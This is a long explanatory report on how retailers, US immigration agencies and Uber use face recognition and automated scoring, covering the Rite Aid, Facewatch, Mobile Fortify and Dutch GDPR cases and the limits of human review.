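A reviewer could have caught some of the errors without any skill at comparing faces. Rite Aid's system matched customers to people enrolled for incidents thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at dozens of stores, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. In the FTC's complaint, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores. One person can't visit 130 stores across the country in five days, so nearly all of those alerts had to be false. A rule suspending any entry with alerts in two distant cities on the same day would have stopped most of them.

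Employees responded to the false alerts by following customers around stores, searching them, ordering them to leave, calling the police and accusing them of shoplifting in front of friends or family, according to Retail Dive's report of the FTC's account. The complaint includes the stop and search of an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also said that the false alerts fell more often on people of colour. Rite Aid's placement of the cameras probably made this worse. *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the privacy group EPIC, points out that the company used them disproportionately in areas where white residents weren't the largest group.

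Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and said the technology was a pilot in a limited number of stores, while the FTC counted hundreds. The company settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images it collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar biometric system, it must run a monitoring programme, and shut the system down if it can't control the risks to customers. It must also tell people when it enrols them and when it acts against them because of an alert, answer complaints in writing, and delete biometric data within five years.

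Notice at enrolment is the most useful of these duties for someone wrongly put on the list, because they can dispute the entry while the evidence still exists instead of learning about it from a guard months later. It would not help someone like Killinger, who was never on the list, but the duties to give notice of an action and answer complaints would apply to him.

Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will see how well the FTC's order works there. The order doesn't bind other retailers, but it shows what the agency has considered reasonable. In December 2024 the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, for claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. That case was about advertising, so it gave shops no further guidance on how to treat customers.

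### Facewatch and the shared list

Rite Aid kept its list within one company, but Facewatch, a British firm founded by a London wine bar owner in 2010, runs a list for many retailers. When a shop reports an incident and uploads a picture of the suspect, other subscribing shops in the area can receive alerts about that person. A theft from one shop can therefore lead to a customer's exclusion from several others where they have never caused trouble.

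The New York Times reported in 2023 that Facewatch sends each match its software finds to a trained "super-recogniser", someone who has scored unusually well on tests of remembering faces. This reviewer has to confirm the match within seconds before the shop receives an alert. An entry on the watchlist lasted a year. The reviewer probably compares faces better than a shop assistant would, and doesn't have to deal with an angry customer. But a reviewer in another building can't ask the person's name, and the shop assistant may trust an alert more if an expert has approved it.

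The check doesn't always catch mistakes. In 2024 BBC News reported on a woman it called Sara, who went into a Home Bargains shop for chocolate. Within a minute an employee told her she was a thief. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her she was banned from every shop that used the technology. Facewatch later admitted to her that it had made a mistake.

In 2025, staff made Danielle Horan, a business owner from Manchester, leave two Home Bargains shops, the second time while she was with her elderly mother. After repeated emails, she learned that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll. Her bank records showed that she had paid, and Facewatch accepted that she hadn't stolen anything. The software had recognised her correctly, so even a perfect super-recogniser would have approved the alert. Checking the till record before adding her to the list would have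 prevented both incidents.

The ICO investigated Facewatch and concluded in March 2023 that it had a legitimate purpose in helping to detect and prevent crime. By then the company had made changes, including focusing on repeat offenders and people who commit significant offences, and the ICO took no further action. Listing someone over one disputed purchase of toilet roll seems inconsistent with that focus. Whether shops follow the policy the ICO approved depends on who checks their reports.

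The British Retail Consortium, the retailers' trade body, estimated that shop workers faced over 2,000 incidents of violence and abuse a day in the year to August 2024, about 70 of them involving a weapon, and that customer theft cost £2.2 billion. A watchlist alert about a man who threatened a cashier last week could give staff time to keep their distance or call for help. However, the consortium's figures don't measure how much crime watchlists prevent.

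A New Zealand supermarket group's trial of face recognition in 25 shops provides better evidence of an effect. Independent evaluators estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, and the country's Privacy Commissioner found in 2025 that the trial complied with privacy law. Each shop kept its own list, and two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted. The result supports using watchlists against violent repeat offenders, but it gives no direct support for sharing them between companies, which the trial didn't do.

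### What a wrongly excluded person can do

In Britain, anyone can ask a shop or Facewatch for the personal data it holds about them, including where it came from. They can also ask for corrections or deletion, and complain to the ICO if they are not satisfied with the answer. The most useful evidence against a wrong entry is a receipt or bank record, along with the shop's footage of the alleged theft if the person promptly asks the shop to keep it. Horan had to find out what the accusation was before she could look for the payment that disproved it.

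A wrong match is harder to fix because the person may have no entry to delete. The company can truthfully reply that they aren't on the list, and the same camera can flag them again the next day. They need to ask when the alert happened, which two pictures the system compared and who confirmed the match. The company will probably need a photograph of them to search its records, which they may not want to provide after being misidentified.

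American customers have fewer general rights. No federal law lets them see a private watchlist, though some states regulate biometric data, and Illinois lets people sue companies that collect it without consent. Killinger could sue the casino because it had detained him, and it paid him to settle. Someone a guard only turns away may have lost too little to interest a lawyer, so complaining to the business is often the only practical step. Its manager can compare the customer's ID with the name on the watchlist entry and look at footage of the original incident, as Sheahan eventually did in Reno.

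## Mobile Fortify and immigration checks on the street

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that officers use to photograph someone on the street and search government records for the face. Two agencies in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use it: Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). By one lawmaker's account, US immigration officials have told Congress that an officer may disregard a birth certificate because of a match from the app. The police officer in Reno did much the same with Jason Killinger's driving licence after a face match, and later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

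### From a photograph to a record

CBP adapted the app from technology used at ports of entry, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. On the street, unlike at passport control, people may turn away, the light may be poor, and the officer may have no name to check the face against.

The app can photograph a face, scan fingerprints without contact, and read the text on an identity document. It sends all this to CBP, whose systems search existing records and return possible matches with biographical details, according to *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, the Argentine newspaper La Nación's summary of DHS's own description. Because CBP owns and runs the matching software, an ICE officer has to judge a result from another agency's system, as the detective in Fargo did.

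The details can include a name, location, social media history and sometimes immigration status. During a July operation in Lake Worth, Florida, a reporter watched ICE officers photograph two Guatemalan men whom a state trooper had stopped. The app indicated that one of them had received a notice to appear in court.

To arrest someone without a warrant, an immigration officer needs reason to believe both that the person is in the country unlawfully and that they are likely to escape before the officer can get one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. A match that identifies someone doesn't establish that they are likely to escape.

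### What one result can seem to settle

An officer who relies on the name and immigration status on a phone screen is answering three questions, though the result can look like a single fact. The face comparison helps answer only one of those questions.

| Question | What the app contributes | How an officer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | A stored face that resembles the new photograph | The person isn't in the database, and the match is a lookalike |
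| What is in the record? | Biographical details, perhaps a past court notice | The officer takes a notice that opened a case for an order that ended one |
| Is the record right? | Nothing | The person has since gained legal status, or a clerk confused two files |

The size of the database makes it harder to identify someone correctly than at a casino door. ICE's plan for a local-police version describes a search of more than 250 million records. Suppose each record showed a different person and comparisons were independent. To keep the chance of a wrong match below 1% for someone who isn't in the database, the software could make only about one false match in 25 billion comparisons.

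Mobile Fortify can match a face correctly and still show an officer the wrong immigration status. Abdikafi Abdullahi moved to the United States from Somalia at 17 and became a citizen in 2016. Mother Jones (2026) describes a video in which an officer scans him with the app while others surround his car. The government may well hold photographs of someone like him from before he became a citizen. If nobody had updated the file attached to such a photograph, the app could identify him correctly but show his old status, and a test of face-matching accuracy would count the scan as a success.

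### Is a match "definitive"?

The birth certificate claim comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, who was describing what ICE officials had told his side. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, repeats the wording that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate". The group attributes this to ICE officials, and the news site 404 Media writes that ICE told lawmakers, but both appear to rely on Thompson's account. He is a political opponent of the administration and was reporting a conversation, not quoting a published rule.

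DHS's public documents contradict him. La Nación's *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes* reports that the department describes results as advisory and not the sole or main basis for enforcement, and tells officers to confirm them with other information. Officers may accept, reject or question a result, according to the article. A DHS spokeswoman has described the app more loosely, as a tool to "support accurate identity and immigration-status verification".

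The two accounts can't both describe the same practice. If an officer sets aside a birth certificate because of a match, the match is the main basis for whatever the officer does next. Perhaps the officials who briefed Congress overstated the policy, or the department wrote down a stricter rule than its officers follow. The instructions officers receive and a count of the cases in which an officer saw proof of citizenship but relied on the app instead would help settle this, but neither seems to be public.

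There is a reasonable argument for not treating a birth certificate as conclusive. It usually has no photograph, so it proves that someone was born in the United States but not that the person holding it is the one it names. People can also borrow or forge one. An officer who has both a certificate and a conflicting match has a real discrepancy to resolve.

Ranking the app's match above the birth certificate doesn't solve the problem, though. Suppose officers scan 1,000 people who show birth certificates, of whom 990 are citizens and 10 are not. If the app wrongly links 1% of the citizens to a removable person's record and correctly links 9 of the 10 others, there will be about 10 conflicts where the app is wrong and 9 where it is right. An officer who always believed the app would be wrong in slightly more than half of them. These numbers are invented, and the app would do better with fewer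 false matches or more false papers. But ICE would need to know both rates to justify a general rule, and it would still have to show that the records are right.

The officer could instead investigate the conflict by comparing the two photographs, checking the date of the record and asking questions that only the person on the certificate could answer. These checks take longer than a scan but far less time than a wrongful detention.

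### One woman and two wrong names

On 30 October 2025, ICE detained a Mexican woman in Woodburn, Oregon, the state where she lives. Court papers call her M-J-M-A-. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day and released her within days, after her lawyers went to court.

An officer had photographed her and run the photo through Mobile Fortify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, which describes the judge's later opinion, reports that the app returned only a "similar person" and that the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else.

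404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different, incorrect names for a woman detained in an Oregon immigration raid in 2025. The state, the year, the testimony and the two results all fit M-J-M-A-, so the reports very probably describe the same woman. Together they are evidence that the app failed in two attempts to identify one woman, and counting them as two women would double the known errors.

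The app linked one face to two people, so at least one result had to be wrong. An officer who had stopped after the first search wouldn't have seen the conflict. This incident refutes the claim that the app's results are always "definitive", though a single case can't provide an error rate.

The officer deserves credit for his doubt, but it did little to help her, because officers were already holding her when they scanned her, and they sent her to Tacoma without a confirmed match. The judge noted that officers could not have been certain of her identity without fingerprinting her. But fingerprints can identify someone only if the government already has a set on file, and they don't show whether the file is up to date.

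### How officers came to Woodburn

Officers used another app, Elite, to decide where to look. One officer described it in court as a map "kind of like Google Maps" that plots people with an "immigration nexus". The term could mean little more than past contact with the immigration authorities, and it could cover lawful immigrants who had become citizens. According to testimony the judge highlighted, Elite's leads were generally "not accurate".

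Acting on intelligence from ICE's Portland office, the team went to an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich" in a group chat. Officers picked number plates at random and had a colleague look up the owners. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming that the driver was the owner.

Each step gave officers a reason to look more closely, but none identified the people they were about to detain. The steps also don't corroborate each other well, because a database of people who have dealt with the immigration system will point to neighbourhoods where immigrants live, and number plates there will often belong to people in the same records. Finding a link to immigration at both stages mostly repeats the same fact, much as Robert Dillon's line-up in Florida repeated the face search that had picked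 him out.

An ICE agent testified that the team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. An officer who stops to check a doubtful match has less time to reach that number.

### What the Oregon court ordered

M-J-M-A- and a second plaintiff, Victor Cruz Gamez, sued on behalf of others in Oregon whom ICE had arrested or would arrest in the same way. On 4 February 2026, US District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered immigration agents there to stop making warrantless arrests unless escape is likely (Rush, 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). Before each such arrest, the agent must decide whether that person is likely to escape. ICE must also report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days.

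His detailed opinion followed on 27 February. He found evidence that officers had a pattern of making arrests without assessing each person's risk of escape, and he described them "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived. He also warned that the tools' data could lead agents to people who were lawfully in the country.

The injunction doesn't ban Mobile Fortify or Elite, and it doesn't set an accuracy standard for either. It would apply even if every match were correct, because an officer who knows who someone is still has to consider whether that person would flee. That step could slow an arrest enough for the officer to notice a doubtful identification, but only if he takes the question seriously.

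The government argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had already fixed the problem by telling agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo reflected what agents were doing on the street. On 2 November he granted the plaintiffs' motion to enforce the injunction and found that the defendants had "consistently failed" to follow it, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Although that finding concerns arrests rather than how officers read matches, it is a good reason not to accept DHS's description of its review procedure as proof that officers follow it.

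### The case for scanning people

Officials say the app has sped up arrests and reduced detentions of people with legal status. The second claim is the stronger argument for the tool, and it is plausible because an officer who can't identify someone on the street may take them to an office and hold them for hours, as police in Reno held Killinger until his fingerprints cleared him. A correct scan could end the encounter in minutes. DHS also lists uses that few people would object to, such as identifying trafficking victims and children who need protection.

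Agents released Jesus Gutiérrez, a US citizen, after a Mobile Fortify scan supported his account of who he was. If they would otherwise have taken him into detention, a ban on the app would have left him worse off that day.

But he had already told them the truth. Agents scanned him because they had stopped him without knowing who he was and then didn't accept his word, so the app fixed a problem the stop had created. Counting his release as a success also ignores how the app affects decisions to stop people. If a check takes only a few seconds, officers may stop people they would previously have left alone for lack of a good reason. More citizens could then be released after scans because officers were stopping more of them.

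The app also can't clear a citizen unless the government already has a usable photograph of him linked to a correct record of his citizenship. Someone who was born in the United States and has never travelled abroad may have no such photograph, so an accurate search would find no match. That isn't evidence that he is in the country unlawfully, but an officer who expects citizens to have a record might hold it against him.

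Officials could support their claim by comparing how many people with legal status were stopped, how long they were held and how many were wrongly arrested in similar operations with and without the app. No such comparison appears to be public.

### How many scans, and how many errors

Officials say Mobile Fortify has been used more than 100,000 times. Illinois and Chicago give the same figure for scans of faces and fingerprints in a lawsuit they filed in January 2026, according to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. The total must be higher by now. DHS sent thousands of officers to Minnesota early in 2026. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) say in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the officers used Mobile Fortify throughout a campaign that Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

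DHS doesn't appear to have published an error rate for scans on the street. If 0.1% of 100,000 scans returned the wrong person, 100 results would be wrong, and at 1%, 1,000 would be. These figures wouldn't measure how many people were harmed, because some scans are repeats, as in Woodburn, and officers may reject some bad matches.

The average could also hide differences between groups. Gurmu and colleagues argue in an opinion piece that Black migrants are harmed most by the technology. Testing that claim would require counts of scans and errors by group, as with the Metropolitan Police's false alerts, but the American figures are much less detailed. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU argues that ICE uses face recognition in the situations that produce the most false matches.

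Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that DHS's public inventory of its AI systems listed several safeguards as unfinished after officers had begun using the app. These included an impact assessment, an independent review, continuing monitoring and a way to appeal. Without monitoring, the department may not know its error rate, and without an appeal process, people who know of mistakes have no regular way to report them.

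### The version for local police

Cox (2026) reported in June, in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, that ICE also plans to give a similar app to local police, potentially at more than a thousand agencies. The officers would be in the 287(g) programme, under which state and local police do some immigration work under ICE's supervision. The plan appears in a privacy document from September 2025, which calls the app the Task Force Module. Biometric Update treats the Task Force Module and Mobile Fortify as the same app.

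The local officer would see much less than an ICE officer does. After submitting a photograph, he would get a text message with either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE.

This design has some merit because an officer who never sees an immigration file can't misread it, and the code directs him to ICE, where someone with more knowledge could check the match. As Biometric Update describes it, the document doesn't explain what that person would check. The officer would be standing in front of the person being identified, who could help confirm the match, but he would have no stored photograph to compare and no name to ask about. If ICE's staff saw only the two pictures and the officer saw only a code, each could assume that the other had checked the match. The EU's two-person rule has exceptions for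 migration control, so it doesn't offer a simple model here either.

People would have little chance to object because the app would give no notice. DHS would keep every new photograph for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that matched nothing. According to the document, officers won't know someone's citizenship at first and may scan citizens. The plan could also extend immigration checks to traffic stops and other routine, unrelated encounters with local police. It remains unclear how police would learn to use the app or how anyone would audit the results.

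### Lawsuits and bills

The Oregon case is the furthest along. Kasubhai certified the class on 24 June, so the case covers people whom ICE has arrested, or may arrest, without the required decisions. Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit* (2026) describes this as an early sign that class actions will replace the nationwide injunctions that the Supreme Court has restricted. The government has appealed against the injunction and the class certification. Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* says the plaintiffs' lawyers want the certification appeal dismissed because the government didn't ask for permission to bring it. Kasubhai refused to pause the case in August, and the next major motions are due in December.

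The Illinois suit challenges the app more directly. The plaintiffs argue that DHS has collected biometric data far beyond what Congress allowed, and give examples of agents apparently scanning citizens without consent. A third suit, in Maine, concerns people not suspected of any immigration offence. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS’ use of facial recognition against protesters* reports that two residents accuse agents of scanning them after they documented arrests in public. The residents object to the government identifying them at all, so accurate matches would make the harm they allege worse.

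House Democrats introduced a bill on 15 January 2026 that would stop DHS from using Mobile Fortify or similar apps except to identify people at ports of entry. Other bills would restrict or ban face recognition by ICE and CBP, and several senators have asked ICE to stop using the app and to answer questions about its accuracy. None of these bills appears to have become law. A ban outside ports of entry would prevent mistakes like the one in Woodburn but would also remove the quick check that helped Gutiérrez. Officers could still stop people like him but would have to decide without a scan whether to believe them.

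## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

Uber's drivers can lose their work without anyone speaking to them. The Dutch data protection regulator found that from 2018 to 2022 the company's software blocked drivers' accounts before any human had looked at the case, and it fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026. In 2023, a court in Amsterdam dealt with a different failure, in which Uber said that its staff had reviewed its decisions but couldn't show that the reviews had made a difference to them.

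### How an app controls access to work

Drivers can earn money through Uber only while the app lets them accept trips. Uber holds a lot of information that can affect whether they can do so, including their photographs, locations, taxi licences and identity documents, according to DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection* (2024).

Uber sometimes asks a worker for a selfie through its app and compares it with the photograph on the account. This is one-to-one verification, so the error that hurts an honest worker is a false non-match. Uber has good reason to check, because London's transport authority refused to renew the company's licence in 2019 after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other people's accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips.

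Other software looks for fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Location data can show that a route was long, but not that the passenger asked for a stop. Intent is even harder to detect, because a driver whose car won't start cancels in the same way as one who never meant to complete the trip.

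Passengers also rate drivers, and Uber can remove a driver whose average stays too low. The removal may be unfair even if the software calculates the average correctly, because passengers can mark a driver down for traffic or for his accent. A reviewer therefore has to read the complaints and decide whether they are about the driving, since checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

Uber can respond to any of these alerts by temporarily blocking the driver or permanently removing them. Reports often call both "deactivation", but the difference matters a great deal in the legal cases.

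### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a general ban, which applies even if nobody objects. The ban still allows Uber to score and remove drivers, as PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* points out, but it applies when the software's output takes away someone's income and no person has meaningfully considered the case.

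A company may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. A company can base a solely automated decision on biometric data used to identify someone, such as a face template, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

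Uber would have trouble fitting its automatic suspensions into these exceptions. Consent isn't freely given if a driver would lose his work by refusing. The contract exception is more promising, because a platform with many thousands of drivers can't have a manager watch every trip. But if a company can assign people to decide what to do about the few trips that look suspicious, it will struggle to show that automating those decisions is necessary. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*, a compliance vendor's analysis, notes that the regulator's announcement doesn't mention whether Uber relied on any exception.

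*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, concludes that companies need a human who can step back in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. That is reasonable advice in the UK, where a 2025 law lets companies automate more decisions if they provide safeguards. In the EU, an appeal is enough only if one of the exceptions applies. Otherwise a person has to consider the case before the decision takes effect, and a good appeal process afterwards doesn't make the original decision lawful.

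The EU may loosen its rule. PPC Land reports that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automation is allowed. A company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made it, which would remove the main objection to Uber's use of the contract exception.

### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation produce a score and another act on it. The EU Court of Justice considered such an arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general explanation. SCHUFA argued that it supplied information and the lender made the decision.

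The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, even though it knew how the score worked, and the lender that had made the decision couldn't explain the score.

The ruling leaves open how much reliance counts as strong. Suppose a lender rejects 98 of every 100 people with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have studied each file and usually agreed with the score. A court couldn't tell which from the rejection rate alone, and would have to see what else the staff looked at and whether it ever changed their minds.

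For gig work, SCHUFA matters most when an outside firm supplies the fraud score or the face match. If the platform relies heavily on that result, Article 22 may apply to the supplier as well. When one company runs the software and employs the reviewers, the question is, as usual, whether the reviewers played any real part in the decision.

### The Amsterdam judgments of April 2023

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on that question on 4 April 2023. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters, after it permanently removed them for alleged fraud. Uber told one driver that its systems had detected irregular trips, and it accused another of using software to manipulate the app. The drivers denied fraud and wanted to know what the accusations were based on.

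Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that software flagged possible fraud, a specialised risk team investigated, and two team members had to agree before Uber removed anyone. If the team worked as described, this would be a stronger check than many in the earlier cases. In Florida, for example, Robert Dillon's face match apparently reached a detective without a second analyst looking at it. A lower court had accepted Uber's account in 2021.

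The appeal judges found that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or that their work had a real influence on what happened to these drivers. On the evidence it had, the court considered the human involvement little more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the removals as solely automated. The phrase echoes European regulators' guidelines, which require oversight to be more than a token gesture.

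Uber lost because it held the information about its own reviewers and didn't provide enough of it. The court didn't find that Uber had invented the risk team or that the drivers were innocent. Placing the burden on Uber seems fair, because a driver in Birmingham can't find out whether two people in another country read his file carefully or just clicked a button. Uber could have provided the reviewers' notes, the evidence they had on screen, the time they spent, and the number of flagged drivers they had cleared, which matters because a second reviewer's approval would have added nothing if the team had never cleared anyone.

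Two other judgments that day concerned how much Uber and its rival Ola had to tell drivers about automated decisions, including the allocation of work and the use of fraud scores. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay two of the removed drivers €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with their right to an explanation, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

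### The fine of August 2026

The larger case began in France, where Brahim Ben Ali and 170 other drivers complained with the help of PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people obtain data about themselves. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) describes the driver removals that the association's research uncovered as automated, with no warning or chance to appeal. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took the drivers' complaint to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020.

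The case then moved to the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP). Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, explains that the AP leads oversight of Uber's privacy practices across the EU because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. The AP announced the fine on 21 August 2026, four days after its decision.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an official statement by the CNIL, which worked with the AP throughout, Uber broke the law when its systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low ratings. The CNIL attributes the breach to "the complete absence of human intervention". The AP separately found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation.

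Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that drivers had lost their income through Uber from one moment to the next. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," she said, as quoted in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). A review on appeal would not have met her objection, because she said that human review should have come first.

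Some summaries make the finding sound more like the Amsterdam one. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* says Uber acted without "meaningful" human involvement, and Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* suggests review was possible but couldn't change the outcome. The CNIL's wording is better evidence because it comes from a regulator that examined the draft decision. Mondaq also ties the fine to SCHUFA, but if nobody took part in the decisions, the AP hardly needed that ruling, because Article 22 plainly covers software that acts alone.

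The two Dutch cases largely concern different decisions:

| Decision | Uber's account | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | Usually brief | AP: no human involvement |
| Permanent removal for suspected fraud | Staff reviewed the case | Court of Appeal: review not shown to be more than symbolic |
| Temporary block for low ratings | No specific reply reported | AP: no human involvement |
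| Permanent removal for low ratings | Never automated | AP: no human involvement |

A driver accused of fraud could therefore have faced both problems, with software blocking him on the first day and a risk team of uncertain competence removing him later. Having a person review each alert before the software blocked a driver would answer the AP's objection, but to satisfy the Court of Appeal, Uber would also have to show that the reviewer knew enough to disagree with the software and sometimes did.

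### Uber's reply

Uber has appealed the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. In the statement printed by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company objects that the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It says it takes decisions about drivers' earnings extremely seriously and is committed to treating them fairly, including through human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal.

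Uber also disputes some of the facts. Sterling reports that, according to Uber, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, those drivers weren't permanently removed without human review, and the company has never automated permanent removals. Uber adds that few drivers were affected, citing 126 removals in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The AP agrees that Uber has stopped the violations, so the word "historic" is accurate. Stopping them helps current drivers but doesn't rebut the charge about 2018 to 2022. On permanent removals, the company and the regulator contradict each other. An early report, NDTV Profit's *Uber Faces $966-Million Fine For Suspending Drivers Through Automated Systems*, said that Uber "no longer" relied solely on automation for permanent removals, which would imply that it once had. Sterling's later report uses "never", which is the better guide to what Uber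 will argue.

The logs for those 126 drivers could settle much of the dispute by showing whether anyone opened the files before the accounts closed. If nobody did, the AP is right. If someone did, Uber has shown that a human was involved, but it would still have to answer the Court of Appeal's question about what that person contributed.

The count of 126 drivers covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022, and it leaves out every temporary block. The fine per affected driver was therefore probably lower than the €6.5 million or so that dividing by 126 gives. Blocks for suspected fraud could easily outnumber removals for low ratings, because a single odd trip might trigger one. According to PPC Land, the AP hasn't published a count of affected drivers, so outsiders can't judge how widespread the harm was. Uber could strengthen its case by publishing the number of blocks, how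 long they typically lasted and how many it reversed.

The regulator calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of that, or €1.78 billion, and the fine is about 46% of it. A court may still reduce or annul the fine. Uber is contesting the AP's fines of 2023 and 2024, which arose from the same group of drivers, and PPC Land cites an analysis finding that courts have annulled, or companies are challenging, close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value. None of the fine goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that his organisation is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

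### Pa Edrisa Manjang and the selfie check

Face recognition was central to a British courier's case, unlike the two Dutch cases. Pa Edrisa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in 2019. Uber introduced selfie checks using Microsoft's software in 2020, and he lost access to his account in 2021. The company told him it had found "continued mismatches" between his selfies and his profile photograph.

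He sued Uber for race discrimination, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union funded his case. The Commission was concerned that he hadn't known how the process worked and had no effective way to challenge it. Uber settled in March 2024, before a full hearing, and he returned to working for Uber Eats. The company maintained that its checks included "robust human review" and that face verification wasn't the reason he had temporarily lost access. No tribunal decided who was right, or whether the software made more mistakes with Black couriers.

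"Continued mismatches" may be one piece of evidence repeated. If the profile photograph is poor, or the software handles a particular courier's face badly, his tenth selfie will probably fail for the same reason as his first. A reviewer who treats each failure as a new reason for suspicion will become more confident in a mistaken judgment every time the courier tries to correct it.

Frequent checks also make it more likely that a courier will be wrongly rejected at some point. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one genuine selfie in 1,000, and a courier has to take three a day for 250 days a year. If errors were independent, the courier's chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year would be $1-0.999^{750}$, or about 53%. In practice errors will cluster, so most couriers may never be wrongly rejected while a few are rejected repeatedly. If those few are disproportionately Black,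 the system may be discriminatory even if a human reviews every case.

Uber could easily have checked Manjang's identity by asking him to show his passport on a video call. Uber said in 2021 that at least two people reviewed a case before it removed a driver after failed selfies, but having one person call Manjang would have been a better safeguard.

### When a block can come before the review

Some automatic blocks are defensible. If a stranger is using a driver's account, a passenger may get into his car before anyone reviews the alert. Blocking the account immediately could prevent an assault, which can't be undone, and the company can pay a wrongly blocked driver for the hours he lost.

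Whether to block a driver before a human reviews the alert depends on how likely the alert is to be right and how much harm each mistake does. Let $q$ be the chance that the alert is correct, $B$ the harm an hour's block prevents if the alert is correct, and $L$ the loss an hour's block causes an honest driver. Blocking reduces the expected harm when $qB > (1-q)L$, that is, when $q > L/(L+B)$.

Suppose a suspension costs an honest driver €20 an hour, while a driver who takes deliberate detours overcharges passengers by €10 an hour. Suspending drivers on an alert would then prevent more loss than it causes only if the alert were right more than two-thirds of the time. If Uber could later refund €9 of that €10, the suspension would prevent only €1 of lasting harm an hour, and the alert would have to be right over 95% of the time. For a possible impostor, a company might reasonably treat an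 hour on the road as equivalent to a €180 loss, and then a 10% chance that the alert is right would be enough. These amounts are invented, and the €180 is a moral judgment expressed in euros, but the required accuracy would still differ between the cases even if the figures were quite different.

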